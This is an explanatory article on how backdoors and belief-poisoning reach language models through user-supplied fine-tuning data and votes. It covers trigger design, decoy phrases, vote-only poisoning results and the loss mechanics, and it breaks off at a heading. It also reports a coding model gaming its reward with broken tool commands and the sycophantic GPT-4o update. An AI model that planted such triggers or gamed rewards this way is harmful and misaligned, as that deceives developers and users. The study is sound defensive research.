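# Backdoors planted through user-supplied fine-tuning data, and why standard evaluations miss them

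## What a backdoor in a fine-tuned model is

A backdoor in a language model is a learned rule that makes the model do what an attacker wants when a particular cue, called the trigger, appears in the input. Otherwise, the model behaves normally. The trigger can be a word, a phrase, a writing style, a topic or a date. An attacker can plant a backdoor without breaking into any system, by getting some suitably written examples into a developer's training data.

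The term "backdoor" comes from computer security, where it means hidden code that admits anyone who knows the right password. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) helped apply the idea to neural networks. They noted that both kinds of backdoor are hard to find because the system works properly on every input that lacks the secret.

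### Fine-tuning and poisoned examples

Developers first pre-train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, to turn a predictor of web text into an assistant. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks on AI from the US standards agency NIST, describes a typical pipeline with two kinds of fine-tuning, one after the other.

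Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on pairs of a prompt and the response the model should give. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make each response more probable after its prompt. For a prompt x and a response y, it lowers the loss −log p(y | x), summed over all the pairs. The loss does not depend on who wrote a pair or whether the response is true.

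Preference tuning trains a model on judgements of which responses are better, such as ratings or thumbs up and down. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare responses to the same prompt, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which response they will prefer. The developer then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

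Supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning both need human-made data, and some of it comes from contributors, meaning anyone outside the training team whose text, ratings or recorded actions can enter the fine-tuning set. A poisoned example is a training example that an attacker has placed or altered to change what the model learns. In supervised fine-tuning, it is typically a pair with the trigger in the prompt and the attacker's chosen behaviour in the response. In preference tuning, it can be just a rating in which the attacker prefers the worse response when the trigger is present.

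In a "clean label" poisoning attack, every altered example still has an answer that a human checker would call correct (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025, *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*). Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) used this approach in *Instructions as Backdoors*, changing only the wording of the task instructions and leaving the texts and labels alone.

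### A toy model that agrees too easily

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a harmless example small enough to follow in full. Khilar fine-tuned a small open model to answer questions about capital cities. Users often include a guess in the question, so the training data taught the model to ignore the guess. If someone asks for the capital of Peru and adds that it is probably Quito, the model answers Lima.

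Khilar then poisoned 12.5% of the training examples. In each of these, the question began with a short phrase, "Quartz ledger:" in one version, and the response agreed with whatever the user had suggested, right or wrong. The full set had 12 examples for each of 171 questions, so roughly 250 of about 2,050 examples were poisoned. After training, the model still answers Lima to the ordinary question, but it answers Quito when the question begins with "Quartz ledger:".

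The training data also contained decoy phrases such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", each as frequent as the trigger and each followed by an honest answer. Because of these decoys, neither "Quartz" nor "ledger" alone predicts the dishonest response, so a model has to learn the combination to fit the data well.

What the model has learned is a conditional policy. Let f(x) be the response that an honestly fine-tuned model would give to input x, let t be the trigger, and let a(x) be the behaviour the attacker wants. The backdoored model g then follows this rule:

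- g(x) = a(x) if t is in x
- g(x) ≈ f(x) otherwise

In the toy model, the bad answer a(x) is the user's suggestion, so it differs from question to question. The backdoor is therefore a rule rather than a memorised reply, and Khilar tested it on 24 capitals that were absent from the training set.

The condition "t is in x" can cover more than inserted text. Fendley and colleagues distinguish concrete triggers, which are fixed changes to the text such as an inserted word, from meta-triggers, which are properties of the whole input, such as its syntax. They also describe attacks that rely on a feature already present in the input, so the attacker changes nothing in it. For example, a backdoor triggered by a political topic would activate whenever any user raised that topic.

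### Three numbers that describe a backdoor

Attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wants, and it is close to 1.00 for a working backdoor. For the toy model, success means following the user's wrong suggestion, and Khilar measured the rate on 96 prompts with the trigger.

Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the model behaves correctly. The toy models scored about 0.88 on another 96 prompts. That is modest for a quiz on capitals, but the change in the score matters more than its level, and a successful backdoor leaves the score where it was before the poisoning. Without the trigger, the models can have followed wrong suggestions at most about 12% of the time, while with it they do so nearly always. Each of the 96 answers is worth about one percentage point, so a test of this size would not reliably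 detect a very small loss of accuracy.

Near-trigger accuracy is the share of inputs with a similar but wrong cue on which the model still behaves correctly. Souly, Rando and colleagues use it in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) to measure how precise a backdoor is. In one experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and they checked that a similar string did not. The equivalent check on the toy model would be to ask about Peru after "Basalt ledger:" and count how often the answer is still Lima.

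Higher values are better for the attacker on all three measures, including the two with "accuracy" in their names. If a backdoor fires on half the phrases resembling its trigger, ordinary users will find it by accident.

These definitions are easy to apply to a question about a capital city, which has one right answer. For an assistant that writes essays or code, correctness has to be measured differently, so Fendley and colleagues replace clean accuracy with one or more measures of clean performance suited to the task. Measuring attack success can also require a judge. When Souly and colleagues tested whether a trigger made models comply with harmful requests, they used another language model, GPT-4o, to classify the replies as compliance or refusal, so the accuracy of the measured success rate depends on how well GPT-4o classified them.

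### Early history

The first backdoored networks classified images. In August 2017, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built a handwritten-digit classifier that failed when a small mark appeared in the corner of the image, and a traffic-sign classifier that mistook stop signs for speed-limit signs when they had a sticker on them. The sign classifier lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on clean images. That December, Chen and colleagues backdoored a face-recognition model with around 50 poisoned samples in a training set of about 600,000, and reached an attack success rate above 90%. In their illustration, the trigger is a pair of reading glasses, and a different pair has no effect. Text classifiers came next. Fendley and colleagues cite work from 2020 and 2021 that inserted rare strings of letters to change the label a model assigned. Xu and colleagues note that research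 then focused mostly on BERT-type models, which people use more to classify text than to write it. In 2023 the attack reached instruction-tuned models, which developers fine-tune to carry out tasks described in words. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) used a trigger phrase to cause errors on types of task that were not in the training data, while Xu and colleagues hid the trigger in crowdsourced instructions. Souly and colleagues have since planted backdoors in a chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in a broadly similar way.

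### Three problems that resemble a backdoor

Bad data can make a model worse. Vassilev and colleagues call doing this deliberately availability poisoning, and one of their examples is a 2008 attack on spam filters. The attackers fed the filter spam stuffed with words from legitimate mail, and it began to block legitimate mail too. This damage usually shows up in standard performance scores because it is large and general. If Khilar had put wrong capitals into the training data with no phrase in front of them, clean accuracy would have fallen. Gu and colleagues describe an earlier attack on shared training in which poisoning 10% of the data made a network misclassify one category 99% of the time. They point out that anyone with a validation set, the held-back data that developers use to check a model, would probably have noticed.

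In prompt injection, the attacker puts hostile instructions into text that the model will read while in use, such as a web page or a document. This works because instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. The attack doesn't change the model's weights, so it ends when the hostile text is removed. Injected text also has to express what the attacker wants, whereas the trigger "Quartz ledger:" contains no instruction and is a signal only to a model trained on the poisoned examples. An attacker could combine the two methods by using a web page to deliver a trigger.

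A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model past its developer's restrictions, for instance by role-play or by encoding the request in a form that safety training did not cover. It works on an unaltered model and exploits a weakness that nobody planted, whereas a backdoor is planted through training data. The two are easy to confuse because the result can be identical. Souly and colleagues trained models to refuse harmful requests except when the trigger followed them, and Vassilev and colleagues describe a planted word of this kind as a "universal jailbreak". Some of the jailbreak literature also uses the term "universal adversarial triggers" for strings that attackers find by searching against a finished model. A developer can respond to a jailbreak by training or filtering against it, but one who discovers a backdoor also has to find the tampered training data, and possibly other models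 that learned from it.

### What the attacker can and cannot do

With user-supplied data, the attacker is a contributor who can add some examples to the fine-tuning set but cannot see the model's weights, choose the training settings or alter the rest of the data. Fendley and colleagues call this attack "data poisoning". They use "model poisoning" for attacks in which the attacker interferes with the training procedure and hands over a finished model.

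Much of the literature assumes a stronger attacker than this. In *BadNets* the attacker is the company that does the training and may even set the weights by hand. Khilar's attacker can choose which parts of the network to train, although the basic version of the toy backdoor needs only poisoned examples. Those examples make up an eighth of the training set, a share few contributors could supply. Fendley and colleagues add that many papers on data poisoning assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure and can test the attack on it beforehand. Experiments with these stronger attackers show that a network can hold a given backdoor, but they are weaker evidence that an outsider could install it. Chen and colleagues come much closer to the contributor's position. Their attacker knows neither the model nor the training set and can slip in only a few samples.

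Some contributors have even less control, for example when a user writes the prompt but another person or another model writes the response used in training. Vassilev and colleagues call this restriction a "label limit", and clean-label attacks are designed to work around it.

The attacker also needs the trigger to appear in the model's inputs after deployment. Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoor attacks as the only kind in the literature that requires control of both the training data and the later inputs. That holds when the trigger is a secret phrase, but if it is a topic or name that other people will mention anyway, the attacker only needs to plant the training examples.

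Souly and colleagues assume an attacker who wants the backdoor to work reliably and stay hidden, and who therefore tries to preserve the model's normal behaviour and abilities. They are more cautious about whether an attacker would have the opportunity to plant one. Developers often buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors, and an attacker could become one of them, but researchers have studied how practical this is much less than they have studied the poisoning of public web pages.

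## How users' data reaches a fine-tuning set

A contributor's options depend on which parts of a training example they control. An example has a prompt, a response and a label that marks the response as good or bad. In supervised fine-tuning the label is implicit, because training treats every response in the set as correct. In most poisoning experiments, the attacker controls all three parts. A chatbot user normally writes the prompt and may rate the response, but the model writes the response itself.

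| Route | Prompt | Response | Label | What usually lies in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public contribution to an instruction set | Yes | Yes | Yes | Manual review, if any |
| Third-party dataset | Yes | Yes | Yes | The original curators' checks |
| Logged chat | Yes | Only by steering the model | No | Removal of personal data, selection for quality |
| Thumbs up or down | Yes | Only by steering the model | Yes | The same, plus pooling with other users' votes |
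| Written correction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Selection for quality |
| Accepting or rejecting code | Mostly | Only by editing it | Yes | Pooling with other users' signals |
| Hired annotation | Usually not | Sometimes | Yes | Training, comparison between annotators |

### Datasets open to outsiders

The most open route is a dataset that anyone can add to. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* attacked models trained on Super-NaturalInstructions, an academic collection of tasks that invites public submissions. Contributors write both the questions and the answers, so the only obstacle for an attacker is whoever inspects submissions. The attacker can attach wrong answers if a developer ingests the data automatically, or submit clean-label examples if people check it. Clean-label examples have correct answers, so they would still work even if the developer's staff relabelled everything.

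Developers also use whole datasets that other people built. The same paper cites FLAN-PaLM, a 2022 Google model fine-tuned on more than a thousand open-source datasets. Whoever maintains one of those datasets controls every part of its examples. Nobody can read a thousand datasets closely, so the developer relies largely on the original curators' checks.

Hired annotators control less of each training example. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, trained reviewers, some of them from outside service providers, judge whether the chatbot's responses were poor, inaccurate or harmful. They also suggest better responses, which Google uses to improve its models. A hostile reviewer could therefore supply the label and sometimes the response, but would have to wait for a suitable prompt. Developers commonly give the same item to several annotators and compare the results. This works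 well for ratings but less well for free text, because even honest annotators will write different responses.

### Chats and ratings

When a chat is logged, the user controls the prompt but has only indirect influence over the response. They can ask the model to repeat a particular sentence, but the developer can still discard or replace the response before training. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, its 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, partly on prompts that customers had typed into its online interface, but hired labellers wrote the responses used for supervised fine-tuning. Users gain control of the label when they vote on a response, and of the response itself when they write a correction.

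The filters that companies describe at this stage mostly protect privacy. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* describes steps to reduce the personal information in training data. Microsoft removes names, phone numbers, addresses and similar details from Copilot conversations before training. A trigger made of ordinary words would pass through such filters.

Some filters select for quality. When GitHub trained a model to suggest a programmer's next edit, it used language models as graders to remove ambiguous or low-signal samples. This filtering could catch clumsily written poisoned examples, but a poisoned example can also be clear and well written.

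Privacy measures may make an attack harder to spot. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company detaches feedback from the user's identity before using it. Google disconnects chats from accounts before service providers see them. Anyone examining the data afterward can't easily tell whether 200 strange votes came from 200 people or from one, so a limit on how much each person contributes would have to apply before the identities are removed.

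### Signals from coding tools

Coding tools collect a label without asking for one, because the user either keeps the suggested code or doesn't. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains directly on this signal. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the idea with a simplified reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

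0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model gains by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The user controls the surrounding code, which serves as the prompt, and the decision to accept. At the time of that account, Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to deploy a new version and collect the data for the next training step.

Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, a model that carries out longer coding tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in which the company gathers billions of tokens of user interactions, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model, runs a set of evaluations and deploys the result. Nobody can read that much data in five hours. But the volume also makes an attack harder. The reward signal is noisy and training needs large batches to make progress, so one user's reactions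 to ordinary requests should have very little effect.

Composer also learned unwanted behaviors without any attacker. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command to a tool, and the model learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because those attempts were not penalized. At another point, it learned to avoid risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Cursor's staff noticed through monitoring that the rate of edits was falling, and changed the reward.

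GitHub adopted a related policy for its Copilot assistant in 2026. The data it may collect includes prompts, surrounding code, thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, and "outputs accepted or modified by you". If GitHub trains on the modified version, a user who edits a suggestion writes part of the response used for training. Tools that act for the user can also record whole sequences of actions, which developers can use as training examples.

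### What the providers' terms allow

Most large providers train on consumer chats unless the user objects. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman et al., 2025) compared the policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as of May 2025. It concluded that all six companies appeared to train on chats by default and that some offered no way to opt out. In September 2026, *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026) reported that most major chatbots still used consumer conversations by default. *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) included Grok and Meta AI among the tools that collect conversations to improve their responses.

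The companies' own documents describe when they train on users' data. According to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*, data sharing is on by default for personal ChatGPT accounts on the Free, Plus and Pro plans. OpenAI may also train on tasks from Codex, its coding agent. Google trains on Gemini chats when the Keep Activity setting is on. In March 2025, this setting was called Gemini Apps Activity and was on by default for adults. Microsoft trains on consumer Copilot conversations unless the user opts out, but excludes minors, people who are not signed in and users in several countries, including Brazil and South Korea. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) set 24 April 2026 as the date from which GitHub would train on interactions from individual Copilot plans unless users opted out.

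In August 2025, Anthropic began asking users of its Free, Pro and Max plans whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presents this as a choice, which existing users had to make by 8 October to keep using Claude. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, read the new policy as a move from opt-in to opt-out. If the earlier rule was opt-in, King and colleagues' finding of training by default fits Anthropic's later terms but fits its May 2025 terms poorly.

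Votes have rules of their own. A ChatGPT user who has opted out of training but then clicks thumbs up or down may send the entire conversation into training. With Keep Activity off, Google still uses submitted feedback, along with as much as the last 24 hours of the user's chats. Anthropic stores the whole conversation attached to a vote for up to five years and may train on it. That can apply to business customers too: by default Anthropic doesn't train on data from its commercial products, but it makes an exception for feedback that customers choose to send. OpenAI likewise excludes business and API data unless the customer opts in. (An API is the interface through which other companies' software uses a model.)

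These defaults hardly matter to an attacker, who can open a consumer account and leave sharing on. They have more effect on how much ordinary data is mixed in with the attacker's.

These terms all describe what a company may do, but not which chats it selects, at which stage of training it uses them, or whether a given vote becomes a training example. Microsoft's *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use*, for instance, mentions models learning from "an aggregated set" of thumbs votes, which could mean several things. Most large providers' terms therefore allow users' votes to influence a deployed model, but outsiders cannot tell how many votes do.

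### Customers who fine-tune a private copy

A company can also pay a provider to fine-tune a separate copy of a model on the company's own examples. The company controls every part of every example, but the fine-tuning changes only that copy. A company that poisons this data therefore mainly harms its own product and the people who use it.

The customer can also be the victim, as when a shop fine-tunes a support assistant on its past conversations, which include text that strangers wrote. The shop is then the developer, and its own customers are the contributors. The dataset is likely to be much smaller than a large provider's, and the shop may have nobody assigned to inspect the data.

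### Shifting a model with votes alone

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested what an attacker could do with only an ordinary user's access. The attacker chooses the prompt and how to vote, while the model writes every response. Because a user can only reward something the model has already written, there seems to be little room to teach it new false beliefs.

A user can get the model to produce a falsehood some of the time by asking it to choose at random between two statements, one true and one false. The user then gives a thumbs up when the false one appears. One false statement used this way was that a "wag" is an animal from the African jungle, though no such animal exists. After enough of these votes enter preference tuning, the model may begin to treat the claim as true when someone simply asks about wags.

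The method works only if the model produces the false statement some of the time. If it never does, the user has nothing to upvote, and if it always does, there is little left to reinforce. In tests, GPT-5 produced the false statement 43% of the time. Among small open models, the rate was about 47% for Qwen 2.5-7B and 68% for Zephyr-7B-beta, which sometimes added text of its own.

Most of the training experiments used Zephyr and a method called KTO, which learns from single votes and does not need pairs of responses to compare. For a prompt x, a response y and a vote f of +1 or −1, KTO lowers the average value of

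1 − σ(f · β · [r(x, y) − z₀(x)]), where r(x, y) = log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

π is the model being trained, and π_ref is the model before this training. r is positive if the response has become more likely and negative if it has become less likely. z₀ measures how far the model's responses to that prompt have drifted overall, β is a constant (0.1 in these experiments), and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training therefore makes upvoted responses more likely and downvoted ones less likely, regardless of who cast the vote.

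The standard training set had 2,000 examples. Ten per cent were poisoned, and the rest came from a public dataset of ordinary preferences. Hillel and colleagues first measured an upper bound by giving the attacker direct access to the data, which let the attacker pair a plain question with the false answer. The model then chose the falsehood in 97% of two-option multiple-choice questions and repeated it in 93% of open questions. Its score on TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%.

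Ordinary users did less well. On multiple-choice questions about the invented animals, the share of false answers rose from 5% to 51%, and to 65% when the attacker added the target question to the end of the coin-flip prompt. These are large changes, but each question had only two options, so a model answering at random would be wrong 50% of the time. The 51% result shows that the model no longer favored the true answers, but it isn't evidence that the model had firmly learned to treat wags as real.

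False financial news worked better. After the researchers upvoted invented headlines, such as one about a 9% fall in the S&P 500, the model chose the false version 80.7% of the time, up from 34%. The starting rate was high because small models readily make things up about markets. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, the rate was still 73%. Across these runs, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their proportion of the data.

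The third target was insecure code. Hillel and colleagues rewarded programs that skipped the check on a website's security certificate, which leaves the connection open to interception. The model then chose the insecure version in 53% of multiple-choice questions and wrote it in 60% of open coding tasks. The second figure is more worrying because people use these models to write code on request.

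The attack was much less effective on open questions about facts. In training sets of up to 5,000 examples, with as many as 40% of them poisoned, the model went back to its original answers about the invented animals and the financial news. It produced the false content only when 5,000 of 10,000 examples were poisoned, and then in just 16% of responses. The attacker with direct access had reached 93% with far fewer examples, so controlling the response makes the attack much more effective. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour a behaviour it is already capable of, such as writing careless code, than to teach it a new fact.

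They also repeated the invented-animal attack with DPO, a method that trains on pairs of better and worse responses. The attack still seems to work, and they describe its effects as comparable to those under KTO, but the numbers look considerably weaker: 11% on multiple choice, relative to the original model, and 5% on open questions.

The researchers simulated user feedback on small open models, and they acknowledge that commercial services may have safeguards that outsiders cannot test. They did not screen for prompts that ask a model to flip a coin, and a provider that did could probably remove many of them. An attacker would presumably then switch to less obvious wording, which the study did not test against a filter.

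These attacks mostly implant beliefs and habits without a secret trigger. Anyone who asks the poisoned model about wags may get the false answer, and anyone who asks for the relevant kind of program may get the insecure one. A topic can serve as a trigger, but here it isn't hidden. The study doesn't show that a user with only prompts and votes can plant a backdoor with a secret trigger, and it reports no near-trigger accuracy. Earlier studies of poisoned preferences did plant triggers, but Hillel and colleagues point out that such work typically assumes an attacker who controls the response as well as the query. There is good evidence that users can poison a model through prompts and votes, and that poisoned preferences can plant triggers, but much less evidence that prompts and votes alone can plant a secret trigger.

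### The GPT-4o rollback

Users' votes have already helped change a deployed model in a way its developer regretted, with no attacker involved. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people and endorsed their ideas, even bad ones. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

On 2 May, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The ratings could have contributed because people tend to like responses that agree with them.

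Before OpenAI released the sycophantic update, its standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users had both gone well. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of OpenAI's release evaluations measured sycophancy, and it went ahead because the other results were good. Users noticed the problem within days because it appeared in ordinary conversations, where they would not have noticed a backdoor.

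### Confirmed attacks

No one appears to have publicly confirmed a case in which a malicious outsider planted a backdoor in a deployed language model through user-supplied fine-tuning data. Hillel and colleagues cite experiments and the sycophancy episode, but no real attack. The closest precedent is probably Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew within a day, after users worked together to make it post abuse. Some of that abuse was text that users had told Tay to repeat, and none of it depended on a hidden trigger.

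The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that attacks are rare. To confirm one, a provider would have to find a trigger that the attacker had tried to hide, trace the behaviour to particular training examples, establish that someone had planted them on purpose, and decide to publish.

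## How training ties a behaviour to a trigger

A backdoor can form without any change to the fine-tuning procedure, which lowers the loss summed over all the examples. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes the poisoned training set as the union of a clean set and a poisoned set, and *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) writes the total as two sums:

L(θ) = Σ_clean −log p(y | x) + Σ_poisoned −log p(a(x) | x + t)

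Here θ stands for the model's weights, x + t is a prompt with the trigger inserted, and a(x) is again the attacker's response. The developer sees only the total, because nothing marks which sum an example belongs to.

### Why the loss favours a conditional rule

Suppose a training set has 10,000 questions like those in Khilar's toy model, each with a wrong guess from the user. The 9,900 clean examples give the correct capital. The 100 poisoned ones start with "Quartz ledger:" and repeat the user's guess.

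A model that ignores the phrase has to treat both kinds of question alike, so it repeats the guess with some fixed probability q. Its total loss is

−9,900 log(1 − q) − 100 log q

For a model that doesn't check for the phrase, the total loss is lowest at q = 0.01, where it is about 560. A model that does check can bring the total close to zero by giving the required response a probability near 1 in every case. Lowering the loss therefore moves the weights towards the conditional rule.

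The model could also memorise the 100 poisoned questions individually. That fails if the same questions appear in the clean data, because then only the phrase distinguishes the two versions. *On the Privacy of LLMs* used this kind of design, with 400 poisoned and 400 clean harmful instructions that differed only in the trigger. Even without matched questions, training favours the phrase over memorisation, because all 100 poisoned examples strengthen the link between the phrase and the behaviour, while only one example strengthens each memorised exception.

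### Why 9,900 clean examples don't drown out 100

Clean examples outnumber poisoned ones by 99 to 1 here, but they hardly change the weights once the model has learned them. For a one-token response that the model gives probability p, the gradient of −log p with respect to that token's score has size 1 − p, which is close to zero when p is close to 1.

Suppose that early in training the model gives the correct response a probability of 0.5 on each of 9,900 clean examples, and the attacker's response a probability of 0.01 on each of 100 poisoned ones. The clean examples contribute 9,900 × 0.5 = 4,950 units of gradient and the poisoned ones 100 × 0.99 = 99, or about 2% of the total. Later, when the clean probability has reached 0.999, the clean examples contribute only 9.9 units, while the poisoned ones still contribute 99, now about 91% of the total.

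The clean examples still preserve normal behaviour. If the model starts agreeing with wrong guesses in ordinary questions, the probability of the correct response falls, the gradients from the clean examples grow again, and training reverses the change. The clean examples do not reverse a change that affects only prompts containing the phrase.

This explanation uses invented numbers and is simplified. Real gradients point in many directions and partly cancel, so adding up their sizes is only a rough guide. The evidence for the explanation is indirect. Khilar built a version of the toy model in which the attacker added a penalty to the loss to hide the backdoor from a detector. The loss on the questions fell to numerically zero, so its gradient vanished and the penalty dominated late in training, however small it was. This supports the idea that a small term can dominate training once the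 model has fitted everything else, although the small term here was a penalty, not a set of poisoned examples.

Souly and colleagues found that when they put more poisoned examples into each batch, the group of examples used for a single weight update, the attack needed more poisoned examples in total. They hypothesise that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, but they leave this for further work.

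### What similar clean examples add

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where the backdoor formed only after they added clean data, which one would expect to dilute the poison.

In their main experiment, Clarke and colleagues instructed Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer only in German. They then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for users who introduced themselves as Michael. The lists contained no German, but earlier work had shown that a model can pass on a trait to a copy of itself through seemingly unrelated data. A copy fine-tuned on just these 5,000 lists never answered in German. Clarke and colleagues then mixed in 100,000 lists that the model had written without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name. After training on the mixture, the copy answered in German to 72% of ordinary questions that mentioned Michael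 and to none that didn't.

Longer training did not explain the result, because the same number of updates on the poisoned lists alone produced no German. The type of clean data also mattered, because the rate returned to 0% when general instructions replaced all the clean number lists.

This set-up is unusual, but a simple image classifier behaved similarly. The researchers put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all 7. The patch then made the classifier call 9.8% of other digits a 7. After they added 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4, with correct labels and no patch, the figure rose to 60.5%. Adding the same number of clean images of other digits lowered it to 6.2%.

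Clarke and colleagues explain this as a problem of attribution. In the poisoned lists, the number task and the name Michael always occur together, so either could account for the German. Clean lists show the same task without the German, which leaves the name as the explanation. They express this in a simple regression model:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

L is the fraction of the behaviour that carries over to ordinary prompts with the trigger. n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists changing the model's response to the task (a) and to the trigger (c). With illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L ≈ 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises L to 0.76, while adding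 unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03.

The formula reproduces the general pattern, but its constants are not measured values. It also doesn't explain why a large enough set of poisoned examples can work alone, as about 50,000 did in a second model, Gemma-3-4b-it.

More often, poisoned examples are enough to teach the behaviour, and the attacker's difficulty is confining it to the trigger. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice. Every conversation had a trigger in its system message, the standing instructions placed before a chat. When the trigger was a string of digits, the model gave misaligned answers to 57.1% of general questions with the trigger present and 48.8% under other system prompts, so the behaviour was barely tied to the trigger. When the researchers added a penalty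 for drifting away from a reference persona, the rate under other prompts fell to 3.3%, while the rate with the trigger was 68.8%.

A contributor can't add a penalty to the developer's loss, but clean examples can have much the same effect. Souly and colleagues paired every poisoned harmful request with a harmful request that lacked the trigger and was answered with a refusal. Khilar's decoy phrases also make the learned rule more exact.

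The developer may unknowingly supply the examples that teach the model to refuse when the trigger is absent. A safety-training set already contains harmful requests followed by refusals, so an attacker who wants a trigger for compliance may not need to write any. Adding more of these refusals is therefore not a safe way to remove the effect of suspected poisoned data.

The loss and the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes, both affect what the model learns. Clarke and colleagues normally used AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight. When they used plain gradient descent in the German experiment, Gemma never answered Michael in German. In another experiment, Qwen learned the planted behaviour but did not tie it to the name.

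### Kinds of trigger

Any feature the model can detect can become a trigger if it separates the poisoned examples from the clean ones. Some triggers are much easier for a reviewer to find than others.

| Kind of trigger | Example | What it means for a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Rare token | A meaningless string of letters | The string looks odd, and a search for unusual text may find it |
| Ordinary phrase | A common name or stock expression | Each prompt reads normally, so the reviewer has to compare responses with and without the phrase |
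| Sentence structure or style | Archaic English | The examples may share no words to search for |
| Topic | A politician or company | The prompts are genuine questions, and the bias may show only across many responses |
| Context | A date in the system message | The cue looks like routine information, and tests run under another date will miss the backdoor |
| Several cues combined | One word in the instructions and another in the question | Each cue also occurs in innocent examples, so neither stands out alone |

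Ordinary phrases vary widely in how well they confine a behaviour to inputs that contain them. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) trained a separate copy of Qwen3-8B for each of several phrases. With phrases that resembled the formatting of a prompt, such as the start of a list of answer choices, the planted behaviour appeared on 94–95% of inputs with the trigger and 0–18% of inputs without it. Fragments of medical text barely confined the behaviour, which appeared on 28–29% of inputs without the trigger, close to the 32% for a model poisoned with no trigger. The paper leaves the reason for this difference to future work.

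Zhao and colleagues suggest one possible reason. Across 120 fine-tuned models, a behaviour leaked less to other prompts when its training prompt had put the model in an internal state far from its usual assistant persona. The correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. Their backdoor results fit this pattern. Without the penalty, the behaviour leaked to other prompts 27.7% of the time when the trigger was a system message that cast the model as an artificial being made by alchemists, compared with 40.3% for a date and 48.8% for the digits. But they varied whole system prompts, so the finding may not carry over to a short phrase in a user's question.

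*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) compared topic triggers with token triggers for slanting a model's answers about a subject. Topic triggers were generally better at producing negative bias, while positive bias was hard to produce with either kind. The attacker in the study builds the model and can poison as much of the data as they like, so we can infer little from the comparison about what a contributor with a few examples could achieve.

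A model may learn a broader trigger than the one in the data. Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, trained Llama 3.2-3B to misclassify texts that contained "James Bond". The full name worked 86.8% of the time. "James" alone worked 42.7% of the time and "Bond" alone 40.8%, compared with an error rate of about 20% without a trigger. When the researchers also poisoned examples containing similar names, "James" alone worked 70.9% of the time. Pairing similar phrases with the attacker's response thus broadens the trigger, and an attacker can narrow it by adding decoys paired with honest responses.

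Other studies differ on how specific the learned trigger is. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger could activate a backdoor, and that the trigger's position in the prompt had little effect. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) used a citation to a numbered section of a technical standard as its trigger. Tests with 42 different prefixes showed that the model had learned a narrower trigger than the expected one, which was any citation of that form.

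### Wrong labels and correct labels

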